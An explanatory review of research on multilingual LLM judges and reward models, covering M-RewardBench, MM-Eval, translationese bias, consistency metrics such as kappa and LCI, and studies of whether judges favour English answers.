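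Models tended to do better in languages with more available text, but the amount of text explains only part of the pattern. Persian and Hindi rank above Indonesian on Gureja and colleagues' scale of language resources, yet Tülu 2 13B DPO scored 57.5% in Persian, 59.4% in Hindi and 72.2% in Indonesian. Script may also matter, since only Indonesian of the three uses the Latin alphabet.

Translation quality also affected the scores. Gureja and colleagues made a second version of the test set with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta that they considered weaker than Google Translate. Scores were 1 to 3 points lower on it, and the best score fell from 83.5% to 81.2%. For LLM judges, this effect is nearly as large as the gap between English and the other languages. Some of that gap may therefore come from Google Translate's errors. The researchers did not test human translations, which could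 have shown how much of the gap those errors explain.

Later results suggest that the gap has narrowed. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash across the 23 languages and 88.8% in English. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the figures are 86.1% and 88.8%. But GPT-4o's loss also shrank, from about 4 points in the 2024 study to 0.2 in this one. Since this was nominally the same model, the size of the gap must also depend on the prompt, the model version or other details of the test.

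### Agreement with English verdicts

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how often their verdicts change with the language. Gureja and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure the agreement between a model's English verdicts and its verdicts in each of the 23 languages, then averaged the results. No model agreed perfectly across languages. Llama 3 70B was more consistent than Gemma 2 9B, although its average accuracy was lower (71.8% against 76.6%). Most disagreements were in the Chat category.

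Kappa here measures a judge's agreement with its own English verdicts, which may be wrong. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right in English. In Spanish it repeats every verdict, including the 20 mistakes, so its kappa is 1 and its accuracy is 80%. In Hindi it corrects 15 of the mistakes and makes 5 new ones. Its accuracy rises to 90%, but its verdicts match the English ones on only 80 pairs. If it picks the first and second response equally often, its kappa in Hindi is 0.6, lower than in Spanish even though it is more accurate.

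Kappa also depends on how the verdicts are coded. If the verdicts are coded as "chosen" and "rejected" instead of "first" and "second", chance agreement in the Hindi example is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and kappa is only 0.23. Kappas from two studies are comparable only if both used the same coding.

Disagreement between languages is more informative than agreement, because when a judge picks different responses in two languages, one of the verdicts must be wrong, as long as the same response is better in both. If its verdicts differ on 20% of pairs, its average accuracy over the two languages can't be higher than 90%. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing which response is better, so the method also works on unlabelled text. Later studies extend the comparison from English and one other language to many languages at once.

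### Does the label survive translation?

These results all assume that the better response in English is still better after translation. Gureja and colleagues tested this by asking native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the responses in a sample of pairs. Before the translations were filtered and refined, the speakers agreed with the English label on 84.1% of pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. Afterwards they agreed on 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%.

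The second set of figures is not an independent check, because the researchers had discussed disagreements with the annotators and updated the labels. Most disagreements were in the Safety category, where annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful response to a refusal, and the researchers treated these choices as errors. Some of the increase may therefore come from annotators learning which responses they were expected to prefer. Even in the final figures, 2% to 6% of labels are in dispute, which is about the size of the average drop for LLM judges. The researchers also mention pairs on which speakers of another language preferred the response marked as worse in English. They report no annotator check for the other languages.

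Translation can remove what made a chosen response better, as with the rhymes for "moon". It can also make a pair easier to judge. RewardBench has 250 pairs that test whether a model answers harmless questions containing an alarming word. In the Indonesian translation of one pair, the user asks for the best way to destroy (*menghancurkan*) an opponent at chess. One response gives chess advice, and the other refuses to help harm anyone, "physically or metaphorically". If the translator had used an ordinary word for "beat", the question would have had no alarming word to mislead the judge.

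The Chat Hard scores in Zhang and colleagues' study fit both effects:

| Judge | Chat Hard in English | Chat Hard in 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.5% | 48.2% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 73.5% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 85.8% | 79.5% |

The two weakest judges did better after translation, while the two strongest did worse. Many rejected responses in this category read better than the chosen ones, which is why a weak judge can score below 50% in English. Machine translation may remove some of that polish, which would help judges that tend to favour it. It may also obscure the small differences that strong judges rely on. The cause can't be determined from the table alone, because the removal of 49 pairs could have contributed and M-Prometheus was trained for multilingual judging. But the table does show that translated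 pairs can be easier to judge. MM-Eval, a test set designed for many languages, relies more on material from native speakers than on translations.

### Translationese bias

Translated text often has an unnatural style, known as translationese. M-RewardBench can't show whether judges prefer this style, because Google Translate produced both responses in every pair. Such a preference would matter when a judge compares a naturally written answer with one that reads like a translation. To test for it, Zhang and colleagues paired texts that people had written or carefully translated with machine versions of the same texts. They made the machine versions by translating each text into another language and back (back-translation), and kept the lengths of the two versions within 5% of each other.

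They used three datasets: Belebele (reading comprehension), Aya (open questions) and XL-Sum (news summaries). For each, they chose up to ten languages with many resources, ten with a medium amount and ten with few. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and only verdicts that stayed the same counted:

$$S_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge chose the machine text in both orders}}{\text{pairs where the judge chose the same text in both orders}}$$

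If a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 160 of 200 pairs, and 40 of those verdicts favour the machine text, its score is 40/160 = 0.25. The score excludes the other 40 pairs, where the verdict changed with the order.

In one version of the test, both texts were correct, so only the style differed. In the other, the researchers also put an error into the machine text, for example by marking the wrong answer to a reading question as correct. The detailed results come from this second version. Each cell shows the score of the original judge, a Qwen3 model, followed by its score after the training described below:

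| Dataset | High-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 0.091 → 0.043 | 0.111 → 0.055 | 0.272 → 0.164 |
| Belebele | 0.081 → 0.012 | 0.091 → 0.013 | 0.126 → 0.097 |
| XL-Sum | 0.071 → 0.022 | 0.095 → 0.012 | 0.172 → 0.069 |

The original judge chose the machine text more often in low-resource languages on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trend for GPT-4o. Results varied widely between languages within a group, from 0.111 in Nepali to 0.472 in Yoruba on Aya. But every average is well below 0.5, so the judge still preferred the human text in most of its consistent verdicts.

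These numbers are weak evidence that judges prefer translationese. A judge could also choose the machine text because it missed the error, which is more likely in a language it understands poorly. In the printed examples from Aya and XL-Sum, the text with the error is otherwise word for word the human text, with no translationese. A stronger test would put the same errors into human text and check whether the judge missed them less often.

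Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that judges favour text whose internal representation is close to that of English, and the second is that they favour predictable text. To measure the first, they compared how similar the human and machine versions' representations were to a typical English one, averaged over all layers of the model. For the second, they measured how predictable each version was to the model when it was also given an English translation. The machine texts that won tended to be closer to English and more predictable.

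Both findings are correlations. Text that is easy to predict may also be simpler or clearer, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't trace the bias to particular training data. The evidence for the first cause is also inconsistent. As their measure of the difference in closeness to English rises, the machine version wins less often according to the main text, but more often according to an appendix.

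To reduce the bias, they trained a judge called DIBJudge, built on Qwen3. It splits its representation of a text into one part that it uses for the verdict and another that is trained to capture closeness to English and predictability. The training penalizes any overlap between the two parts and compresses the first so that it keeps only the information needed for the verdict. A simple classifier could tell human from machine text 82.4% of the time from an ordinarily trained judge's representation, but only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing, from the part DIBJudge uses for its verdict.

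DIBJudge had lower bias scores than the original judge in every group of languages. On Belebele, the improvement was weakest for low-resource languages, where the score fell from 0.126 to 0.097, although Zhang and colleagues write that the improvement was strongest for these languages. The 8B version of DIBJudge scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6% for mR3-Qwen3-8B, a judge of the same size trained on the same data without the DIBJudge method.

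## MM-Eval: a test set designed for many languages

*MM-Eval* (Son et al., 2024) tests judges on 4,981 response pairs in 18 languages, from English and Chinese to Basque and Swahili. A separate subset in 122 languages shows how a judge's scores change with the language. The version presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the same structure. The pairs are mostly not translated from English, which avoids most translation errors. But unlike in M-RewardBench, the pairs differ between languages, so a low score in one language may mean only that its pairs are harder.

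### The five core subsets

| Subset | Pairs | Languages | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | Correct solution to a maths problem | Wrong solution from the same model |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | Reply that people rated higher | Reply that people rated lower |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | Correct answer to a task about the language itself | Answer with errors |
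| Language Hallucination | 1,203 | 7 | Answer in the user's language | Similar answer with foreign words mixed in |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | Refusal of an unsafe request | Answer that complies with it |

In the Reasoning subset, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote both solutions to each problem. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. For a 45-hour week, the chosen solution adds $400 for the first 40 hours and $60 for five hours of overtime, and gets $460. The rejected one counts only one hour of overtime and gets $412. As on JudgeBench, the final answer determines which response is right.

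The Chat pairs come from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and rated the replies. In one pair, a user asks whether the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, will kill us all. The chosen reply says the question is open, while the rejected one says the risk is quite low and mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. People could reasonably disagree about which reply is better.

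The Linguistics subset includes the kind of task that Gureja and colleagues had to remove from M-RewardBench because it doesn't work in translation. One English prompt asks for ten pairs of homophones, words that sound alike. The chosen list has pairs such as "break" and "brake", while the rejected list mixes real homophones with pairs such as "ears" and "nose".

Language hallucination is a fault in which a model slips into another language. In a Basque example, the user asks whether cities should invest in more green space. The rejected answer is nearly identical to the chosen one, but it contains foreign words such as "mental health" and "expansion".

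The Safety prompts come from a dataset of requests designed to trick models into unsafe answers, for instance by disguising a harmful request as fiction. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the refusals. The unsafe answers are machine translations of existing ones.

No language appears in all five subsets. Telugu appears only in Reasoning, so a judge's Telugu score measures only maths, while Galician has only Linguistics and Safety pairs. A judge's overall scores in two languages are therefore not comparable, and even within a subset the pairs may differ in difficulty between languages.

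### Results for the models of 2024

Son and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges and reward models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models averaged 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model, scored highest at 76.2%, followed by GPT-4 at 74.6%.

The table shows six of the twelve, with each score averaged over the languages in the subset. The paper's appendix prints the open models' scores on three subsets under the wrong headings, so this table lists them under the subsets whose pair counts they fit.

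| Model | Reasoning | Chat | Linguistics | Language Hallucination | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.1% | 73.5% | 91.7% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0% | 75.4% | 77.8% | 69.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.9% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 53.4% | 7.8% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 71.9% | 63.8% | 60.4% | 97.4% | 53.9% |
| FsfairX 8B | 78.0% | 73.6% | 79.1% | 87.6% | 14.4% |
| Skywork 8B | 75.0% | 63.5% | 77.6% | 83.6% | 81.7% |

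Skywork ranks first because of the Safety subset, without which GPT-4 would lead by about 83% to 75%. Son and colleagues attribute the low Safety scores to the adversarial prompts. But a judge that was only confused by these prompts would score around 50%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.8%, which shows that it strongly prefers the answer that does what the user asked. The subset therefore measures whether a judge puts safety above helpfulness, which depends on its training and prompt as well as how well it understands the language.

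Accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on Linguistics and 18.4% lower on Safety. The Linguistics figure is weak evidence, because Galician is the only low-resource language in that subset and has just 75 pairs. GPT-4 scored 92.0% in Galician and 79.3% in German, and GPT-4o scored 86.7% in Galician and 68.0% in German. German scored lower even though it has far more text available for training, so its pairs are probably harder.

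The Safety figure covers three low-resource languages, and scores differ a lot among them. Skywork scored 91.3% in English and 86.5% in Galician, but only 65.6% in Swahili and 64.5% in Basque. Galician is close to Portuguese and Spanish, which may help a judge that has seen little Galician.

Reasoning shows the opposite trend. The 12 models averaged 69.3% in English, 72.1% in Telugu and 73.5% in Swahili. Son and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote the rejected solutions. Its mistakes in English look convincing, but its wrong solutions in Telugu or Swahili are often clearly wrong and therefore easier for the judge to spot.

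The selection of problems may also have contributed. A pair requires a wrong solution, and a strong model gets few easy problems wrong in English. English has only 115 Reasoning pairs, compared with 222 in Telugu and 215 in Swahili, so the English pairs probably come from harder problems. Either way, the higher scores don't mean the judges read Telugu better than English.

### Newer judges

Scores have risen since. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on data in 72 languages and compared them with other models on both multilingual test sets. Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison for DIBJudge, and the GPT-4o, Gemini and DIBJudge figures below come from their paper. The other figures come from *MR3*.

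| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 87.5% |

MM-Eval can separate judges that score almost the same on M-RewardBench. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B and mR3-Qwen3-14B are 0.2 points apart on M-RewardBench and almost 10 points apart on MM-Eval. The larger gap could come from a better grasp of the languages or from a difference in how the judges handle unsafe requests, since Safety scores had the widest spread among the earlier models. The training data for mR3 and DIBJudge also included multilingual safety and maths examples, which could have affected their scores. A single average can't distinguish these explanations, so MM-Eval scores are much more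 informative when broken down by subset.

### Scores in 122 languages

While the core subsets test which response a judge prefers, the Language Consistency subset tests the scores themselves. Son and colleagues built it from Belebele, a collection of reading tests with the same content in 122 languages. Each prompt is a request for a multiple-choice reading test in a given language. The chosen response is a real Belebele item, with a passage, a question, answer choices and the correct answer. Son and colleagues made the rejected response by shuffling these parts between items so that they no longer fit together.

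In one example, the chosen response has a passage about human evolution and asks when a species may first have walked on two legs. The rejected response combines a passage about courier companies with a question about colonization, and its answer choices include "Football" and "Photographing wildflowers". Anyone who can read the language would notice that these parts don't fit together, so a judge that fails on such an example in Malayalam lacks a very basic ability in that language.

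Son and colleagues plotted the scores that GPT-4, Skywork and Prometheus 2 8x7B (an open judge) gave to good and bad responses. For all three models, the gap between good and bad responses was smaller in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. On average, good responses got lower scores and bad ones got higher scores.

An average near 3 can come from a mixture of confident but unfounded 1s and 5s rather than from cautious, middling scores. Prometheus 2 gave the human evolution item 5 out of 5 in English and 1 in Malayalam, where it complained about a question on the battery life of a device that the item never mentions. It gave the courier item 1 in English and 5 in Amharic, where it praised a passage about library services.

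Son and colleagues summarise the changes in the gap with the Language Consistency Index (LCI):

$$\mathrm{LCI} = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{g_\ell}{\max_{k \in L} g_k}$$

L is the set of languages, and g is the score gap in a language, meaning the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. If a judge has gaps of 3.0 points in English, 2.4 in Korean and 1.2 in Swahili, dividing each by the largest gives 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and their mean is 0.73. Because the LCI is a ratio, researchers can use it to compare a judge that scores from 1 to 5 with a reward model whose scores run from −25 to 0. OpenAI's judges had an LCI of about 0.8 or more, while the open judges and reward models mostly did not exceed 0.6.

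The same division removes any information about how well the judge tells good from bad. A judge with a gap of 0.3 points in every language gets a perfect 1.0, although it barely separates a real reading test from a nonsensical one. The judge with gaps of 3.0, 2.4 and 1.2 is better in all three languages but scores lower.

The index also depends heavily on the judge's best language. If the English gap in the example grows from 3.0 to 4.0 and nothing else changes, the LCI falls from 0.73 to 0.63. That is reasonable for a measure of equality between languages, but it makes the LCI a bad target for improving a judge. Publishing the average gap or the accuracy alongside the LCI would solve much of this problem.

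The LCI also misses a shift that affects both responses equally. If a judge gives the chosen and rejected responses 4.0 and 1.0 in English but 4.5 and 1.5 in Hindi, the gap is 3.0 in both languages and the index is 1.0. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found shifts of about this size. Four LLM judges and four reward models scored the M-RewardBench responses one at a time in 23 languages. The LLM judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81).

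Such a shift matters when a program accepts every response that scores above a fixed threshold. On the Safety pairs, a Skywork reward model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with one threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One bad answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, but its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed. The two newer judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also gave higher scores in lower-resource languages.

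This seems to conflict with MM-Eval, where good responses lost points in low-resource languages. But both studies found leniency toward bad responses, and the choice of languages could explain the remaining difference. M-RewardBench covers 23 widely used languages, while Belebele includes many that a judge can hardly read. A judge that understands a text only vaguely may score it generously, and one that doesn't understand it at all may score almost at random. Machine translation could also have affected the comparison with English, which was the only untranslated language in M-RewardBench and got the lowest scores from the reward models.

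### Best-of-32 as an outside check

A test set for judges is useful if judges that score high on it also do well in practice. One way to check this is best-of-N selection, which Malik and colleagues used for RewardBench 2. The judge or reward model picks one of N answers to each question as the best, and the researchers count how often its pick is correct.

Son and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write 32 answers to each question in a multilingual set of competition mathematics. Five reward models of similar size, from 7 to 13 billion parameters, each picked the best answers. The researchers then tested how well the reward models' scores on each test set predicted these results, using R², the share of the variation in the five results that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for.

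| Test set | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Eval | 0.848 | 0.0265 |
| RewardBench (English) | 0.232 | 0.4109 |
| M-RewardBench (translated) | 0.007 | 0.8902 |

Five reward models are too few to establish that MM-Eval is the better predictor. Its R² corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, but the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.99. The interval for M-RewardBench runs from −0.9 to 0.9. The intervals overlap so much that the true correlations could be the same. MM-Eval's p-value is also above 0.017, the stricter threshold that accounts for testing three test sets.

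The check also covers only mathematics. Both the check and MM-Eval's largest subset, which consists of maths problems, depend on whether the final answer is correct. We can't infer from this result whether MM-Eval predicts how useful a judge is for advice, essays or safety filtering.

Anugraha and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on preferences from two reward models, Nemotron-Multilingual-49B and mR3-Qwen3-14B, which are nearly tied on M-RewardBench but far apart on MM-Eval. With mR3, the higher scorer on MM-Eval, the trained model correctly answered 44.0% of competition maths problems across 38 languages, compared with 42.4% with Nemotron and 40.2% before training. In open-ended conversations, the Nemotron-trained model did better. GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, preferred that model to its own reference answers 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the mR3-trained model. This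 is only one pair of reward models, but the result fits the view that a high MM-Eval score predicts success in maths better than in chat.

### Shortcuts in the response pairs

The way a test set's responses are produced can leave clues to the label that are unrelated to the skill being tested. A judge can then score well without that skill, or score badly because the clues mislead it.

The Safety pairs have the most obvious clues. The chosen response declines the request, so a judge that always preferred the refusal would score 100% without reading the request. It would also prefer refusals of harmless requests, a fault that the harmless questions in RewardBench's Safety category would reveal. Refusals are also usually short, which helps judges biased toward short answers and hurts those biased toward long ones.

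Translation gives judges another way to tell the responses apart. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language, but the unsafe answers in languages other than English are machine translations. A judge biased against translationese would tend to choose correctly for the wrong reason, while one biased toward it would lose points, most of all in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues' judge chose machine text more often. Part of the 18.4% drop on Safety could therefore come from the style of the responses. Researchers could estimate how much by machine-translating the refusals too and checking whether the drop shrinks.

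GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals, so self-preference could also favour it as a judge. Any such advantage was too small to matter much, because GPT-4o-mini chose its own refusals in only 26.3% of the pairs. GPT-4o wrote some of MM-Eval's other responses and also produced corrupted versions. When both responses in a pair come from the same model, a preference for that model's style doesn't help a judge predict the label, but the corruption itself can help.

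In the Language Hallucination subset, for example, a judge can find the rejected response by looking for foreign words, without understanding the answer. In Arabic, Bengali and Korean, a program that counts Latin letters could detect any English words. This is a fair way to solve the subset, because it is meant to test whether judges spot foreign words, but a high score is weak evidence of other abilities. The Self-Taught Evaluator was nearly perfect on Language Hallucination, but on the Linguistics subset it scored 46.7% in German and 48.0% in Galician, slightly below chance.

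The reading tests have a similar weakness. The question usually repeats words from the passage in the chosen response but not in the shuffled one, so a program that counts shared words could often tell them apart. Researchers could report the scores of such simple programs alongside those of the LLM judges, as Perrella and colleagues did with sentinel metrics for translation. A judge's score would then count as evidence that it understands the language only if it beat both the letter counter and the word counter.

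## The same content in many languages: does the verdict stay the same?

An LLM judge should reach the same verdict on the same content in every language. Researchers can test this with parallel data, meaning the same content in several languages. Gureja and colleagues compared a judge's verdicts in each language only with its verdicts in English. Later studies compared many languages at once, changed the language of the prompt, or put answers in two languages side by side.

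### Fleiss' kappa

In a multilingual test, Fleiss' kappa treats each language as a rater, although one judge gives all the verdicts. For each item, the researcher counts the pairs of languages in which the verdicts match. If a judge accepts an answer in three languages and rejects it in a fourth, the verdicts match in three of the six possible pairs, so agreement on that item is 0.5. The average over all items is the observed agreement, P̄. The rest works like Cohen's kappa:

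$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

Here p_j is the share of all verdicts, across items and languages, that fall into category j. Its square is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random both fall into that category.

Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. Suppose the verdicts match in 85% of language pairs. If half of all verdicts are "yes", chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. If 90% are "yes", chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17, even though the verdict changes with the language just as often.

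### The 25-language study

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on parallel data in 25 languages. The judges, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use. The prompt was in English and named the language of the text. The judge wrote a short justification and then either called the answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5.

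No task covered all 25 languages. The last two columns average the published kappas of the five judges:

| Task | Languages | Items per language | Kappa, correct or incorrect | Kappa, grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (XQuAD) | 11 | 1,191 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Maths problems (MGSM) | 11 | 250 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Translation (WMT23) | 8 | 196 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Next line of a dialogue (XDailyDialog) | 4 | 996 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
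| Summaries (WikiLingua) | 18 | 142 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Fu and Liu put the average agreement between languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa, at about 0.3, and later papers often repeat that figure. Their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o did best, averaging 0.34 on yes-or-no verdicts. Agreement on grades looks worse partly because Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as being as different as a 1 and a 5.

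These low kappa values don't mean that the verdicts usually changed with the language. Wrong answers are hard to find in parallel form, so Fu and Liu had the judges assess only the datasets' own correct answers. A good judge therefore marks nearly every answer correct. Kappa would be undefined for a perfect judge, because the formula would divide zero by zero, and just below zero for a judge that made a single mistake.

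This design also makes it possible to work out the raw agreement. Since every answer was correct, a judge's accuracy is simply its share of "correct" verdicts, which gives the chance agreement. For the questions about a passage, the calculation gives:

| Judge | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Language pairs with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% |
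| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.5% | 0.36 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-3.5 has the second-lowest kappa, yet its verdicts changed least often. GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries have the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, but they match in only 79% of language pairs. GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected few answers and rarely rejected the same answer in several languages, so its mistakes look haphazard, and its low kappa reflects that. But raw agreement is more useful for judging how often a verdict depends on the language.

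Fu and Liu also checked whether more accurate judges were more consistent. Across the five judges, the rank correlation between accuracy and kappa ranged from −0.5 for translation to 0.7 for summaries. Five judges are too few for a reliable correlation, and lopsided verdicts distort it further. Every answer in the study was correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have had 100% accuracy, and the results can't show whether judges accept more wrong answers in some languages than in others.

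Agreement with English was highest for European languages. On the passage questions, Cohen's kappa between English and Spanish or German verdicts ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On the maths problems, Llama 3.3's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002, so its English verdicts were no help in predicting its Telugu verdicts.

The wording of the prompt also affected kappa. When GPT-4o graded the passage answers with a general rubric, asking for an explanation raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.32. With a rubric that described every grade in detail, kappa was lower, at 0.21 without an explanation and 0.22 with one.

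### Model size and multilingual training

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Fu and Liu tested versions of Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters and found no steady trend. On translation, the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest one. The 32-billion version of Aya Expanse was more consistent than the smaller version, but only slightly on translation.

They also conclude that multilingual training doesn't directly improve consistency, because Aya Expanse did no better than the other judges. This is a weak test. Aya Expanse averaged 0.27 on yes-or-no verdicts, well above Llama 3.3 70B at 0.16 and the same as Qwen2.5 72B, which is more than twice its size. The models also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of multilingual training.

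*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the same models trained to judge on data in different languages. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained only on English judgments reached a correlation of 0.586 with the reference scores in Basque. Training in several languages raised this to 0.760, while the English correlation fell from 0.838 to 0.802. For Latxa, a Llama model already adapted to Basque, the gain in Basque was smaller, from 0.765 to 0.805. These results suggest that training in several languages can make a judge much better in a low-resource language, but they don't show whether its verdicts also became more alike across languages, because the correlations only measure agreement with reference scores.

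Fu and Liu's remedy was a majority vote among Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse. They emphasise that the vote was usually far more consistent than the worst of the three, but it beat the best one in only two of ten tests, both with yes-or-no verdicts. Voting helps if you don't know which judge to trust, but the best judge alone may do better once you have tested all three.

### Newer judges in English and Chinese

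Pairwise tests avoid the problem of lopsided verdicts because the better response can come first half the time. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used the 419 LLMBar pairs, in which one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it. GPT-4.1 mini translated the pairs into Chinese and into a natural mixture of Chinese and English, and four judges compared every pair in both orders. The accuracies in the table count a tie as half correct, and the last two columns show how often the verdict differed from the English one.

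| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Changed in Chinese | Changed in mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |

The verdicts stayed the same in 86% to 89% of cases. With balanced verdicts, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is roughly 0.7 to 0.8. GPT-4o's raw agreement in the 25-language study was similar, between 79% and 91%, but its kappas were between 0.17 and 0.54. Most of the difference in kappa therefore comes from the balance of the verdicts, so it doesn't show that judges have become more consistent. Yin also tested only one other language, one with plenty of training text.

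Some changes were improvements. Between English and Chinese, the correctness of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts changed in 14.1% of cases, while its accuracy, with ties counted as wrong, was 6.2 points lower in Chinese. So about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right.

Some of the verdict changes may come from the translation. Yin told the translating model to preserve every error, because a translation that fixed the rejected response would make the label wrong. A program flagged 19 items in which the length or the numbers had changed a lot. After those were excluded, the verdicts still changed in 9.1% to 13.8% of cases. But the program can't detect a translation that fixes a mistake in wording or logic.

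### Do judges prefer English answers?

Yin also showed the judges the chosen response in English next to its own Chinese translation. The right verdict is a tie, and the judges gave it in 82% to 98% of cases. When they chose one version, it was more often the Chinese one. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%. These four judges therefore show no general preference for English over Chinese.

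Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, reached a different result with seven judges, including GPT-5.1, and 15 languages. They used exam questions that professionals had translated from English, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one. The judge had to pick one of the two and was instructed to ignore the language they were in. When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B performed close to chance in the two African languages.

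In the main test, one answer was in English and the other in a second language. The preference for English is the difference between two accuracies:

$$\text{Preference} = \text{Acc}(\text{English answer correct}) - \text{Acc}(\text{other answer correct})$$

Suppose a judge chooses between an English answer and a Swahili answer, only one of which is correct. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 60% of the time when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 30 points, the difference between the two rates. A judge that always chose English would score 100 points. A judge with poor Swahili need not show any gap, because if it can tell whether the English answer is right, it can accept or reject that answer and always choose correctly.

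Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse still almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus, a judge trained for multilingual use, almost always favoured the answer in the language of the question. Zhou, Luo and colleagues ran most tests with the answers in both orders to cancel out position bias, but ran GPT-5.1 in only one order to save money, so its results in this part are less certain.

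The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Yin's judges compared two equally good answers and could declare a tie. Zhou, Luo and colleagues made judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, so a judge that couldn't tell which was right still had to pick one, and it may then favor the language it handles best. Their study also covered many languages with far less training text than Chinese.

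As with translationese, judges may favour text that is more predictable to them, and English is usually the most predictable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues measured predictability with perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. M-Prometheus's preference correlated only weakly with the difference in perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4). Adding the language to the statistical model improved its predictions of preference, most of all for Yoruba. However, the perplexity measurements were noisy, and the researchers acknowledge that such noise makes the separate effect of language look larger than it is.

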